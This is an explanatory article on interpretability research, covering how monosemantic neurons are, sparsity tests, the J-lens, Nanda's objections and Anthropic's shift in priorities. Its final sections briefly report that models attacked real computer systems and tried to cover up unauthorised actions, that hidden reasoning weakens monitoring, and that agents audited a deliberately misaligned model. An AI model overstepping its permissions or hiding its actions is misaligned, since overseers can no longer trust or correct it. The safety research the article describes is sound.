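GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so the jump from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. Sampling error can't explain it, because a random sample of 500 gives a margin of only about four percentage points. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The 2023 project measured how well a written description predicted a neuron's values, and a neuron can have one main meaning without a description that passes such a test. The figure for Qwen3-32B also counts poles. If 90% of poles have one main meaning, and a neuron's two poles are independent in this respect,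 both poles have one main meaning in only 81% of neurons.

Cammarata acknowledges that the number is imprecise. It depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His audit tool looked only at the preceding text, so it sometimes reported unrelated functions for this neuron when the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Some errors therefore made neurons look more mixed than they are. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%.

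Neurons can also seem to have a clearer single meaning than they do, because an investigator who keeps looking for a pattern will often find one. Cammarata describes a neuron that was mostly active on "pr" but also on base64 strings in web addresses, which turned out to encode words containing "pr". That connection was real, and anyone can check it by decoding the strings. Many other connections are matters of judgement, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found shared patterns just as readily for random directions. A count of interpretable neurons therefore means little unless the same people or tools also count how many random directions seem interpretable.

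### Sparsity, modes and prediction

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The team asked how many neurons matter at once, how many different roles a neuron has, and whether a short description can predict its behaviour.

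Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is convenient because strong activations are also the easiest to describe.

For the second question, the team traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar patterns into *modes*. By this standard, whether a neuron has one meaning depends more on what it does in the computation than on whether the texts that activate it look alike to a person. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team used random directions as a baseline in this part of the study, which is the right kind of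 control for the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found.

For the third question, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time against random text.
- A language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
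- A language model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure has the same weakness as balanced scores for latents. If the errors are evenly split and the neuron is active in one passage in a hundred, only about one in six of the passages that the description picks out would activate it. The 73% is a share of the damage that any such simulation could repair, so the share of the total damage is smaller. That test is still demanding, because it measures whether a description preserves what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The test with new text is also good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, though not that they cover everything.

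Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a little-known group's first post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same kind of test on 23 open models. The group allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
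|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high. Whether that counts as sparse depends on the purpose. The falling share suggests that neurons become more specialised as models grow, but someone who wants to explain a prediction has more neurons to account for in a larger model.

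The group also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out the shared expert, a part of the layer that processes every token. Counting the shared expert's neurons, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched, raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together would lower it to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. The group hasn't repeated that check on the model that Goodfire used, and nobody has yet reported an independent replication of the group's measurements.

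### The John neuron and the J-lens

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines neurons by their outputs. Its first example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which contributes to the answer "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel.

This neuron's output has the same effect in both contexts, although the neuron looks clearly polysemantic if judged by the text that activates it, since password cracking and the Gospels have nothing in common. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The example fits Olah's point that a variable gets its meaning from how the program uses it.

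The neuron's gate is open only when its value is negative, so in practice it adds a positive multiple of $-w$. Someone who interpreted $w$ instead would be reading the wrong pole and would get the direction backwards.

To find out what an output vector means, Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens. A simpler tool, the logit lens, is a useful introduction to it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives the formula:

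$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h)=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token. When applied to the stream at an early layer, the formula gives the scores the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Those layers do add to the stream, so the logit lens can give misleading results for a vector that mainly affects them.

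The J-lens also reads vectors in terms of tokens, but it has its own vector for each token in the vocabulary. It comes from Anthropic's research on whether language models have a global workspace, a common format in which a model can write an intermediate result once for many later processes to read. A researcher can compare a neuron's output with these vectors to see which ones it resembles. For example, suppose the neuron's output weights $w$ have a dot product of −0.5 with the vector for "John". When the neuron's value is −4, its output has a dot product of −4 × −0.5 = 2 with that vector, so the neuron pushes towards "John". The J-lens can't directly name an idea that has no token of its own, because it only has vectors for single tokens.

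A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so the text can change only the size and sign of its contribution. If the vector mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it was active. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

That claim is narrower than saying 99% of neurons have one meaning. It doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole, because the two never occur at once. It also gives little information about when a neuron is active. Someone who used the John neuron to watch for hacking would get false alarms from people discussing the Bible. One could even argue that "John" isn't a single concept here, since the tool and the evangelist share only a name, though the name is what matters for producing the next token.

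Shone and Dunlap tested two other objections to neurons. One is that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare neurons in different places. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The other objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be readable even when it is distributed.

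*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen for what activates them and what they add detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. At steering, they did about as well as trained methods, whereas SAE latents had done poorly in AxBench. The two studies used different tests, so they don't show that neurons are better than latents, but they suggest that researchers should include neurons as a baseline when they evaluate a dictionary.

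### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Cammarata already concedes part of this in the essay, saying that the exact percentage depends on where one draws the line and matters little for interpretability. He cares more about why things share a neuron. If a neuron's roles are related in how the network uses them, a researcher can list them as a small group, whereas in an arbitrary mixture the known roles would give no clue to the others. Tigges and colleagues give a more concrete answer by grouping a neuron's roles according to its connections. They also accept that some neurons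 are genuinely polysemantic.

These answers shift the claim from "one meaning" to "a few meanings that a person can list", which is weaker but easier to defend. The difficulty is deciding which meanings count as "related". A V shape connects cats and cars, and it predicts other images that the neuron should respond to, such as foxes. "John" predicts other people and things called John. If a proposed connection makes no such predictions, the person looking for it may have invented it. Testing descriptions on new text, as Tigges and colleagues do, is therefore a better reply to Nanda than any percentage. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study to check the 90% figure.

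Nanda's other objection is harder to answer. Hindustan Times reports his concern that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but it illustrates how researchers could know what each neuron does separately without knowing what they do in combination.

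Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates. As in a crossword, each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, so explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts that matter most. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative. The measurements so far can't settle the disagreement, because a 2.9% rise in average loss could include a large effect on a rare, dangerous behaviour. If the behaviour appeared on one token in a million, and removing the weak activations raised the loss on that token by 10, the average would rise by only 0.00001. Researchers who ignore weak activations could therefore miss the kind of behaviour Nanda has in mind.

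### Dividing the weights, or describing activations in words

Neurons and latents both divide up a model's activations, but researchers can also try to divide up its parameters. Sharkey and colleagues treat decomposing the network as the first step in reverse engineering it, and Lucius Bushnaq's example of the elephants led him to suggest starting with the weights. In the simplest case, a weight table $W$ is the sum of two parts, each of which reads one direction $r$ and writes another direction $o$. Its effect on an activation is then

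$$Wh=(r_1\cdot h)\,o_1+(r_2\cdot h)\,o_2$$

If $r_2\cdot h$ is zero on some text, deleting the second part doesn't change the result. Parameter decomposition looks for parts that add up to the model's weights, with only a few needed on any one input. The parts describe operations, so a single decomposition could include one that reads "elephant" and another that reads size, without requiring the two directions to add up to the activation. But many different sets of parts can add up to the same table of weights, so the method depends on assumptions about which set is simplest, and its results need the same tests as a dictionary's.

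Natural-language autoencoders describe an activation in text that a person can read directly, instead of with an SAE's list of latent values. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the text shows that Claude Opus 4.6 plans to end a couplet with "rabbit", much as attribution graphs had shown for Haiku. According to a forum post under the same title as the paper, AI agents with this tool did better than baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and could succeed without seeing its training data. The text doesn't show which parts of the model compute what it describes. It could also contain plausible details that aren't in the activation, as long as they don't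 make the activation rebuilt from the text much worse, so a surprising description needs confirmation by other means. The team checked its findings from real audits with independent methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. Nanda, Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

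Lindsey begins with the needs of current safety work. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading their output. He gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example, and cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing at the time. These are reasons to want usable tools soon, but they don't show whether a full decomposition is possible. An investigator can learn a good deal from one well-tested latent, neuron or description without knowing whether the rest of the model can be decomposed in the same way.
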